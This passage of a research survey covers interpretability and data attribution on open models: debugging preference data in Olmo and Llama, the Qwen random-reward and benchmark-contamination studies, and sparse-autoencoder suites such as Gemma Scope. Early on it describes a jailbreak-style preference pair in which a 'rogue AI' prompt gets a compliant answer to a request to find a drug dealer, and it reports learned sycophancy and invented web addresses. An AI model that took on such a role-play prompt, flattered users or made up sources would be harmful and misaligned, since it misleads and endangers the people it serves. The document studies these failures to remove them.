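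They then ran the preference training and compared the model's responses before and after. This method's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed (R² = 0.9). A second method, which looked at how the preferred responses differed for particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. The team had expected it to do worse, because a typical group of prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, so this part of the study depended on Ai2's dataset rather than an Olmo model.

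The most serious prediction was that Dolci would teach models to comply with unsafe requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives an example of a preference pair responsible for this. The prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and tells the model to act as a rogue AI and find a dealer for a certain substance. The preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses.

To test fixes, the team turned to Olmo as well as Llama. They scored each response by how far its activations pointed along a refusal direction, which they had calculated from the model before preference training. One fix removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response refused most strongly compared with the preferred one. The other, reward shaping, kept all the pairs but changed the training objective to

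loss = −log σ(βd + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)).

d measures how much the model has come to favour the preferred response, β sets the weight of d, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The refusal scores of the preferred and rejected responses are s⁺ and s⁻, and λ is negative. If the preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses, the added term is positive, which makes the loss small from the start and leaves the model little to learn from the pair. If the preferred response is the refusal, the term is negative and the model learns more from the pair.

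| Model and training | Harmful response rate | Score for answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B before preference training | 12.0% | 89.6% |
| With standard preference training | 13.2% | 98.0% |
| With 5% of pairs removed | 5.8% | 93.2% |
| With reward shaping | 1.4% | 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B before preference training | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| With standard preference training | 14.3% | 100.0% |
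| With 5% of pairs removed | 5.1% | 97.6% |
| With reward shaping | 3.4% | 96.4% |

Both fixes kept nearly all of the improvement in general ability. On the 7-billion-parameter model, standard preference training raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 54.1% to 62.9%, and the two fixed versions reached 63.3% and 64.0%. But the model with the lowest rate of harmful responses also refused many more harmless requests. The results for the larger model are more convincing because Bhalla and colleagues tried only one setting of each fix on it, whereas they tried several on the smaller model and reported the best.

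The fixes worked much less well on narrower behaviours, which the team tested on Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for resources on sensitive subjects, the model gave 37 non-existent web addresses before preference training and 412 after. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the preferred response only reduced this to 354. The model also learned to praise users who asked confused questions about physics. The praise rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale, and the best fix lowered it to 1.80.

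The strangest case involved requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Preference training made the model more willing to write these stories, but removing the relevant preference pairs made almost no difference. The team found a likely reason in the data from the previous stage, supervised fine-tuning, which contained substantially more such examples. Other preference pairs that encouraged fan fiction could then have strengthened what the model had already learned.

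*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar pattern for supervised fine-tuning. The experiments used a scaled-down version of this stage, training a small set of additional weights for Olmo 3 7B on 1% of the data. Many behaviours still appeared after filtering, even in models trained only on coding or reasoning examples. The researchers' best guess is that fine-tuning shifts the model into a general assistant-like mode that brings these behaviours with it, so no small group of examples is responsible. Refusal was the main exception, which fits the Goodfire results, where the successful repair also concerned refusal.

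Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, also raises the question of which training stage is responsible. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used the source labels in Ai2's published data to score Olmo 3's training datasets separately, from the pretraining mix to the preference pairs, by the activations they produced in the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. A researcher with only the finished model would have no such list of datasets to compare.

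### University studies of Olmo 3

At Georgia Tech, the doctoral student Glenn Matlin and his co-author Chandreyi Chakraborty looked for the origin of an ability rather than a fault. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes their study of social reasoning, which is the ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document affected a particular answer. The standard formula is

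influence = gᵀH⁻¹h,

where g is the gradient of the model's error on the test question, h is the gradient of its error on the document, and H describes how the error curves as the weights change. Roughly, a document scores highly if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also improves the answer.

Dolma 3 has about 1.26 billion documents, too many to score individually. The team sampled 5.68 million, or about 0.45%, spread across 576 categories of topic and format, and calculated a score for each category. They did this for four tests: SocialIQA for social reasoning, ARC-Challenge for scientific reasoning, and two sets of MMLU questions, one on social science and one on science and engineering, for factual knowledge.

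The study found that the model's answers on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, drew unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. Its answers on the other tests drew more on explanatory text, such as technical documentation. The sources for social science knowledge were therefore more like those for engineering knowledge than those for social reasoning. Text with a lot of dialogue also mattered more for both reasoning tests than for the two knowledge tests.

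These scores are estimates, so Matlin and Chakraborty also tested them by making Olmo 3 unlearn documents from the literature category. Its SocialIQA score fell further when it unlearned the most influential documents than when it unlearned random ones. The random documents served as a control, because unlearning any literature might damage the model's grasp of stories. The result supports the ranking within that category. It is weaker evidence about how the ability developed, because unlearning alters a finished model, and a model that had never seen those documents might have learned the same thing from others.

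Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists further studies that combined Olmo's weights with its records. A team from Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that reworded benchmark questions in training data can make a model's progress look greater than it is. An exact text search like OLMoTrace's can miss these reworded copies, so finding no match doesn't guarantee a fair test. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center used Olmo 3 with infini-gram to study how models reason about drug names. Groups at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins studied demographic bias in clinical applications and whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on.

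Ai2 says a fully open model was essential in every case, though it has an interest in saying so. The claim is plausible for the work on benchmarks and knowledge cutoffs, where the training data are part of what the researchers were studying. But researchers can measure bias in any model and need the training data only to look for its source.

### Limits of size, cost and records

The largest Olmo has 32 billion parameters, and the largest fully open models in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, Apertus and K2-V2, have 70 billion. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 57.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, while Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size, scored 67.3%. Neither is close to the current frontier. As with Pythia, researchers cannot use Olmo to study abilities it lacks.

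Repeating the training is also expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that the original 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. This excludes most of the research that went into the recipe. The smaller model costs less to train, but still more than most universities can afford. Its pretraining alone would take about 214,000 processor-hours at the reported speed of 7,700 tokens per second per processor. That would cost about $430,000 at the same rate, and a group with eight H100s would need about three years.

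Ai2 also offers a 150-billion-token sample of the pretraining data, and the same eight processors could train a model on it in about a month. The sample is large enough for comparing two versions of the data, but the resulting models would be trained on less than 3% as much text as Olmo 3.

Because of these costs, most retraining experiments in this area concern post-training. A team can start from Ai2's checkpoint, change some preference pairs and repeat only that stage. To study pretraining, researchers usually have to rely on text searches, influence estimates and unlearning, which give weaker evidence of cause than a new training run.

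Other language models generated much of Olmo's post-training data. In the preference pairs for the Think models, Qwen3 32B supplied the preferred responses and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, according to Interconnects. A researcher can trace a behaviour of Olmo's to a particular Qwen response, but not to the data behind that response, because Qwen's training data are unpublished.

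## Company open-weight models: Llama, Gemma and Qwen

Many interpretability researchers work on open-weight models, which come with much less information than OLMo. The best-known families are Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google and Qwen from Alibaba.

### Why researchers choose them

Researchers are drawn to these models mainly because they are capable. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several models of similar size on the mathematics test MATH-500. Before any further training, Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.6%, its mathematics version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4%, and OLMo 2 7B scored 9.0%.

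Some of the models are also small enough to fit on one good graphics processor. At the usual two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes and needs at least two of the 80-gigabyte processors common in research. Activations and gradients need additional memory.

Unlike Pythia, all three families include chat versions, so researchers can study refusal, flattery and other behaviour that comes from post-training. TransformerLens, a free library for mechanistic interpretability, loads models from all three families into a common format, so researchers can use the same code to record or patch activations in any of them. Some models also have ready-made dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope for Gemma 2.

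### The CSET study

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has studied what researchers do with such models. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, chose eight open-weight families, mostly by their popularity and performance on Hugging Face. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mentioned it in the title or abstract. They reviewed about 550 papers and found 258, published between 2019 and 2024, that used a model in a way that required its weights. (Some papers mention more than one family. Without the duplicates, the figures are 516 and 242.)

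| Family | Developer | Papers with two or more citations that mention it | Papers reviewed | Papers that needed the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1,163 | 100 | 49 |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 522 | 100 | 58 |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute | 229 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 226 | 100 | 50 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 197 | 100 | 66 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 35 | 35 | 11 |
| Qwen1.5 | Alibaba | 11 | 11 | 6 |
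| Phi-3 | Microsoft | 11 | 11 | 6 |

The last column doesn't rank the families by use, because the team stopped at 100 papers for the five most mentioned families. Gemma was not among the eight families.

Miller and colleagues sorted the work into eight kinds of use. Five are impossible without the weights: training a model further on large amounts of general text, compressing it, combining it with other models, testing it on different hardware, and modifying it in other ways. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals usually require the weights, though some closed models allow a little of each through their interfaces. Prompting doesn't require them. For comparison, the team found 137 papers that used closed models. Researchers prompted GPT-4 or Claude 3 in 129 of them and fine-tuned OpenAI's older models in the other eight, which the team found only after a special search.

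Fine-tuning was the most common use of open models, at 67% of the papers. Another 27%, about 70 papers, examined a model's internals. This category is the closest to mechanistic interpretability, but it also includes studies that use a model's gradients to design attacks on it.

Universities and other educational organisations contributed to 87% of the papers and companies to 50%. About 35% had authors from both. Miller and colleagues think the academic share is high mainly because academics are more likely to publish, though the figures also fit the idea that academics depend on models they can't afford to train.

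The study lists other limitations. Its search missed papers that use a model without naming it in the title or abstract, and citations are an imperfect measure of influence. Hugging Face data probably understate the use of Chinese models, so the study includes two Qwen families that didn't meet one of its criteria. Selecting for popularity and performance also excludes models that researchers value for their training data or checkpoints. The study therefore can't show how often researchers choose Llama over Pythia or OLMo.

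### From Llama to Qwen

In the CSET sample, the two Llama families account for 108 of the papers that needed weights and the two Qwen families for 17. That balance is out of date because the study covers models released by April 2024, and Miller and colleagues warn that papers and citations take time to appear.

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues called Qwen the "de facto choice" for research on training models to reason with reinforcement learning. They cited ten papers whose conclusions came from experiments centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and attributed the models' popularity to their open weights and strong reasoning. Longpre and colleagues analysed Hugging Face downloads and found a similar change in the wider market, where Meta, Google and OpenAI lost ground to Chinese companies in 2025.

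Two papers from 2026 illustrate the shift from Llama to Qwen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tested seven open-weight models for memorised benchmark questions: four Qwen models, two Qwen models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further, and Olmo 3. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) began with four models, three of them from Alibaba, Qwen's developer. These examples don't establish how common Qwen is across the field, and researchers still use Llama. Goodfire's 2026 study of preference data, for example, relied heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024.

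When many teams use the same model family, a peculiarity of that family can look like a general fact about language models. Researchers can guard against this by repeating an experiment on models from other families. To find out where the peculiarity came from, they usually need information the developer has kept private.

### What the companies withhold

None of the eight model families in the CSET study came with its pretraining data or full documentation of how the developer used that data. Llama, Gemma and Qwen releases typically consist of a base model and a post-trained version, without the checkpoints in between. A researcher can compare the two and find that refusal appeared during post-training, but can't tell whether it came from example responses, preference pairs or reinforcement learning. Researchers could tell this for Olmo because they had checkpoints from each stage.

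The technical reports for Llama, Gemma and Qwen describe the general method of post-training but omit most of the examples and many of the settings. Xiao and Aranguri removed the examples responsible for a strange behaviour in OLMo 2 and repeated the post-training stage, but a team that finds such a behaviour in Llama can only fine-tune the finished model to add or suppress it.

Gemma 2 has a further gap in its history because Google trained the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next, whereas in distillation it learns to match the larger model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If the text continues with "cat" but the larger model gives "dog" a probability of 30%, the small model learns to give "dog"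 about 30% too.

Google didn't identify the larger model, so outsiders can't examine it or its training data. If a researcher finds a direction for some concept inside the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the model may have formed it because the concept was common in the text or because the larger model's probabilities reflected it. Even a complete copy of the text wouldn't show which. As with Gemma 3, the imitation also complicates comparisons by size. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter version in the ordinary way, so the two versions differ in training method as well as size.

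### What the licences permit

Qwen has the most permissive licence of the three. Alibaba distributes Qwen 3 under Apache 2.0 (*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, 2026), a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and republish the model for any purpose if they keep the legal notices. Most sizes of the earlier Qwen2.5 use the same licence, but Alibaba limited the 3-billion-parameter version to non-commercial use.

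Meta wrote its own licence for Llama. The Llama 3.1 version allows researchers to modify the model and publish the result, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" and its users must follow Meta's list of forbidden uses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Meta grants no licence to individuals or companies based in the European Union for Llama 4 or for the Llama 3.2 models that process images.

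Google's terms for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also let users modify and republish the models and forbid a list of uses. The terms cover any model trained to imitate Gemma, and Google reserves the right to restrict uses that it believes break them.

The licence differences mainly affect university groups that publish modified models, because a group that modifies Llama or Gemma has to pass Meta's or Google's conditions on to everyone who downloads the result. They hardly affect a group that only records activations. None of the licences gives researchers a right to see the training data.

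### The random-reward experiments

A series of experiments on Qwen shows how missing data can mislead researchers even when they have all of a model's weights. The experiments concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers to a question and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

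Shao and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each type of reward and measured the change in its MATH-500 score.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the original model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
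| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each response had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, yet training Qwen on them produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Rewards unrelated to correctness nearly always failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Two previously published methods, including one that trains on a single example, were also retested, and both worked on Qwen but often did nothing for other model families. Researchers who had tested them only on Qwen could easily have credited the method with an effect that depended on the model.

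Some of the improvement may not have been in mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the Qwen base models scored much worse when the question came in Alibaba's official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and reported discrepancies. But a low starting score doesn't explain why random rewards helped Qwen and not Llama.

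### Three explanations

To explain the improvement, Shao and colleagues examined how Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered problems before the training. It wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, so the model may have improved by writing code more often.

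It remained unclear how coin tosses could strengthen a habit. In the training method, called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer receives a score known as its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Random rewards give every answer the same chance of a positive or negative advantage, so the effects should cancel out on average.

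The first version of the paper did not settle what caused the gains. The February 2026 revision attributed them to clipping, a safeguard against large changes. GRPO stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the new probability exceeds the old one by a set fraction, say 20%. A token that starts at 50% reaches this limit at 60%, but one that starts at 85% can never reach its limit of 102%. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

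In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated an upper bound on this effect and concluded that it was too small to teach the model anything. They proposed instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce. They reported gains in Llama models and QwQ as well as Qwen-Math. QwQ is also an Alibaba model, so only the Llama results extend the finding to another developer's models.

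Wu and colleagues suspected data contamination, meaning the test questions were in Qwen's training data. On this explanation, Qwen had memorised many of the answers, and almost any training on mathematics prompts could help it retrieve them.

### Were the test questions in Qwen's training data?

Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data, so researchers can't search it for test problems as they could with OLMo's. Wu and colleagues instead tested indirectly, by giving each model the first 60% of a problem and checking whether it reproduced the rest word for word.

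| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets were released after the Qwen2.5 models, and neither Qwen model could complete any of their problems. This is strong evidence that the Qwen models had been trained on many of the older problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem's text.

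The team then generated long arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in anyone's training data. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues took this to rule out the idea that Qwen improves simply because it is good at mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because the new problems are also a different kind from those in MATH-500. They are bare calculations with decimal answers, and the team had to replace the usual reward of 0 or 1 with one that gave partial credit for near misses.

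Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They copied activations from a version trained with spurious rewards into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain carried over. Patching the MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, recovered more of the gain than patching attention heads. Accuracy stayed high up to layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21. The team concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could also raise or lower the model's scores on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons. They found no comparable pattern in Llama.

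The weak point is how the team chose its examples. It treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, but a question the model had learned to solve would also meet this condition. The evidence from partial questions makes memorisation the more likely explanation for MATH-500. Still, a team with the training data could have checked which questions were in it, and then whether the proposed circuit was active only for those questions.

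The completion test can also produce false alarms. Anand, who works at Meta, ran it on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 as a control. Given 80% of each problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. There were no exact matches when the models were given 60% of the problem or less, so Wu and colleagues' main figures remain valid. Scoring that accepts close matches produced false alarms even at those lower percentages.

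To separate memory from guesswork, Anand counted only the problems that one model could complete closely and models from other families generally couldn't. By this measure, when given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled 11.4% of MATH-500, while the two Qwen 3 models recalled 0.6% and 1.4%. Yan and colleagues had found the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Anand tested smaller Qwen 3 models, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

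A contaminated model can also score low on a recall test. DeepSeek built two of the models in Anand's test from Qwen2.5-Math models. These two showed almost no recall, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base of the larger one, could complete more than half of the problems. Later training may have removed the ability to recite the problems without removing the benefit of having seen them.

Benchmark contamination also affects models from companies other than Alibaba. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared four newer models with Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predate MATH, the benchmark from which MATH-500 is drawn. Pythia had a contamination score of about 15%. Gemma 2 2B scored 26.3%, Qwen3-4B 45.9%, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct 51.2% and Falcon3 3B Instruct 70.8%. The paper concludes that all four newer models had probably seen part of the benchmark. Replacing Qwen with Llama may therefore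 change the amount of contamination without eliminating it.

### What the OLMo models add

Researchers can test the contamination explanation on OLMo 2 because its training data are searchable. Anand searched the data for a 25-word passage from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough, and found 77 of the 219 passages. OLMo 2 had therefore trained on text from many of the test questions too, but its MATH-500 scores stayed roughly flat under random rewards. Evidently, having the questions in the training data is not enough for random rewards to raise a model's scores. The model may also need to have seen the questions often, or together with their solutions, and it is unknown whether Qwen did either.

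Contamination isn't always necessary for random rewards to improve a model, either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it improved by an average of 13.7 percentage points and the earlier one by 2.9.

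Chen and colleagues' theory can't explain that difference by itself, because both checkpoints received rewards for the same wrong answers. Something about the later checkpoint made it respond better to the same training, though its gains varied widely between runs. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average.

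The prompts also affect the results. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards can help Qwen2.5-Math-7B when all the training prompts concern mathematics and the model already tends to answer correctly, but they do harm when the prompts cover many subjects.

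*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause of the original Qwen result as unsettled, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules. Contamination very probably contributed to the MATH-500 gains, but the size of its contribution is hard to determine without Qwen's training data, or at least a count of how often each question and its solution appeared in that data.

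The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new training methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control. Both steps can reveal that a result depends on Qwen. Repeating the experiment on Llama or Gemma can't show where the dependence came from, because none of the three developers has released its models' training data.

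## Released dictionaries: how they are made, what they cost and what users inherit

Researchers can use a ready-made dictionary to search a model's activations for concepts without training a sparse autoencoder themselves. The best-known set of dictionaries is Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Each dictionary belongs to a separate network with its own training text, settings and errors, so users depend on the decisions of the dictionary's makers as well as those of the model's developer.

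### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activations per token at the end of each layer, but it presumably distinguishes far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible because the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap a little. The overlap does little harm because only a few concepts matter for any one token. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover these directions from unlabeled activations.

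It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the encoder as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where x is the list of activations for one token, and W_enc and b_enc are learned numbers. The encoder calculates a score for every latent, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The result, f, is a list of how strongly each latent is active. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

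x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's strength, sums the results and adds a fixed offset, b_dec. A dictionary with 16,384 latents might use about 50 of them for a typical token.

Training minimises the loss

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀.

The first term is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents, and λ is the penalty for each one, so activating another latent reduces the loss only if it lowers the squared error by more than λ. If λ were zero, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents for every token and copy the activations almost perfectly, but there would be little reason for any latent to match a concept. With a higher λ, the autoencoder uses fewer latents per token and reconstructs the activations less accurately.

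Most versions of the design differ in how they limit the number of active latents. Early ones penalised the sum of the latents' strengths instead of the count, which made the autoencoder underestimate those strengths. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest scores for every token. Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU function, which gives each latent its own threshold and sets any score below it to zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. That number changes in jumps as a threshold moves, which leaves no useful gradient, so DeepMind had to train the thresholds with an approximate one.

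A finished dictionary contains directions but no names for them. To find out what a latent responds to, a researcher can read the passages that activate it most. When there are many latents, researchers usually have a language model write an explanation of each one from some of these passages, then test whether a model can use the explanation to tell which other passages activate that latent.

Researchers measure a reconstruction's accuracy by the share of the variation in activations that it fails to explain. They can also replace the model's real activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. In Gemma Scope, replacing the residual stream, the list of activations that passes from layer to layer, worsened predictions the most, probably because small errors there affect every later layer.

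### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder imitates a computation, usually that of an MLP. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it takes the MLP's input x and tries to predict the MLP's output, so the first term of its loss is

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Transcoders help researchers analyze circuits. An MLP's output isn't proportional to its input, so it is hard to measure how much a latent before the MLP contributes to one after it. If researchers replace the MLP with a transcoder and hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between the two latents becomes linear, and they can calculate its strength from the weights. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also train "skip" transcoders, which add a term W_skip x to the prediction. This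 term covers the linear part of the MLP's behavior, and the latents represent the rest.

On Gemma 2 2B, replacing an MLP's output with a transcoder's harmed the model's predictions more than replacing it with the output of a sparse autoencoder trained on that MLP's output, at the same number of active latents. An earlier study of GPT-2 Small had found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues could not say why the results differed, but they suggested possible reasons, including the newer model's different MLPs and a mistake in one of the two implementations.

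### What Gemma Scope cost

Gemma Scope's main release contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. DeepMind published several versions of each autoencoder with different sparsity, for a total of over 2,000. They cover three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream. Most earlier work on models of this generation covered only the residual stream at a single layer, which is enough to look for concepts but not to trace a circuit from one layer to the next.

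DeepMind trained each autoencoder on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3 did, and its stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk.

The storage follows from simple arithmetic. For one site in Gemma 2 9B,

8 billion tokens × 3,584 values × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

or about 104 tebibytes (a tebibyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, and a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). All the sites in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models together need about 17 pebibytes. DeepMind kept the activations on disk because it trained many autoencoders on the same ones. By its estimate, storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs no more than a tenth as much as running the model to produce them again.

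The autoencoders themselves train quickly. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could train one with 131,072 latents on a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. But the chips need more than a gibibyte of activations per second to keep running, so a group with enough processors might still lack the storage.

A university group can train a single dictionary if it uses less text than DeepMind did. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each dictionary on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100. At that rate, training one dictionary for each of the 78 sites in Gemma 2 2B would take 39 days on the same processor. Each site would then have a dictionary with one width (number of latents) and one sparsity setting, trained on 1/32 to 1/8 as much text as DeepMind used.

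Smaller groups sometimes cover a whole model this way. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has a dictionary for each of the 64 layers of a recent Qwen model, each trained on only 110 million tokens of coding text. According to its documentation, an earlier version trained on 50 million tokens is better at reconstructing activations from the model's written reasoning. More training on code apparently made the dictionaries worse at other text.

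Using dictionaries takes far fewer computing resources than making them. A dictionary with 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million weights, which take up 1.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing the weights at this lower precision made almost no difference. Loading dictionaries of this width for all 126 sites at once would take roughly 240 gigabytes of memory, compared with 30 gigabytes for dictionaries of 16,384 latents.

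### Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and has autoencoders and transcoders for every layer. The first Gemma Scope covered only three layers of the largest Gemma 2 model and had transcoders only for the smallest.

Every dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 also has a version for the chat model. For the few chat dictionaries in the first release, DeepMind put ordinary pretraining documents into Gemma's chat format. For Gemma Scope 2, it took prompts from two public collections of conversations, generated responses with Gemma 3, and fine-tuned the base model's dictionaries on the results.

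The suite also includes cross-layer transcoders, a design from Anthropic. When a model spreads one concept over several layers, separate transcoders may each have a latent for it, and a circuit diagram will then show the same concept several times. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. McDougall and colleagues traced a prediction by the 1-billion-parameter chat model with both kinds of transcoder, and the cross-layer version accounted for a given share of the influence on the prediction with fewer latents.

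DeepMind released cross-layer transcoders only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, most likely because of the memory and computation they require. If a latent can write to its own layer and every later one, a model with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 pairs of reading and writing layers. That is 351 pairs for the 26 layers of the 1-billion-parameter model and 1,953 for the 62 layers of the largest. Each pair needs its own decoder weights, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. The computation would grow just as fast, but DeepMind kept its growth roughly proportional to the number of layers by writing special code that takes advantage of how few latents are active. The weights still had to be split across many processors.

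For the larger models, researchers can instead use crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several layers together. DeepMind limited them to four layers spread through each model.

### Other suites and tools

Llama Scope, from a group at Fudan University, came out a few months after Gemma Scope and covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. University groups rarely produce a full suite for a model of this size. Llama Scope offers less choice than Gemma Scope, with two widths per layer and a single sparsity setting of 50 active latents.

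Alibaba's model team, Qwen, followed on 30 April 2026 with Qwen-Scope, which it announced as a set of practical tools for steering models, sorting training data, finding the causes of faults such as repetitive text, and choosing benchmarks (Qwen, 2026). The release covers seven models. The Daily Pac's *Qwen AI Releases Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists five of them, with 1.7 billion to 27 billion parameters. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of the weights process each token. According to *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, the dictionaries describe the residual stream, with 50 or 100 latents active at a time. Researchers who want to trace circuits through Qwen's MLPs need transcoders from elsewhere.

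| Suite | Year | Models covered | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of 27B | Autoencoders at three sites per layer; transcoders for 2B |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Autoencoders in two widths, with one sparsity setting |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2025 | All five sizes of Gemma 3, base and chat | Autoencoders and transcoders for every layer; crosscoders on four layers; cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest |
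| Qwen-Scope | 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Autoencoders for the residual stream |

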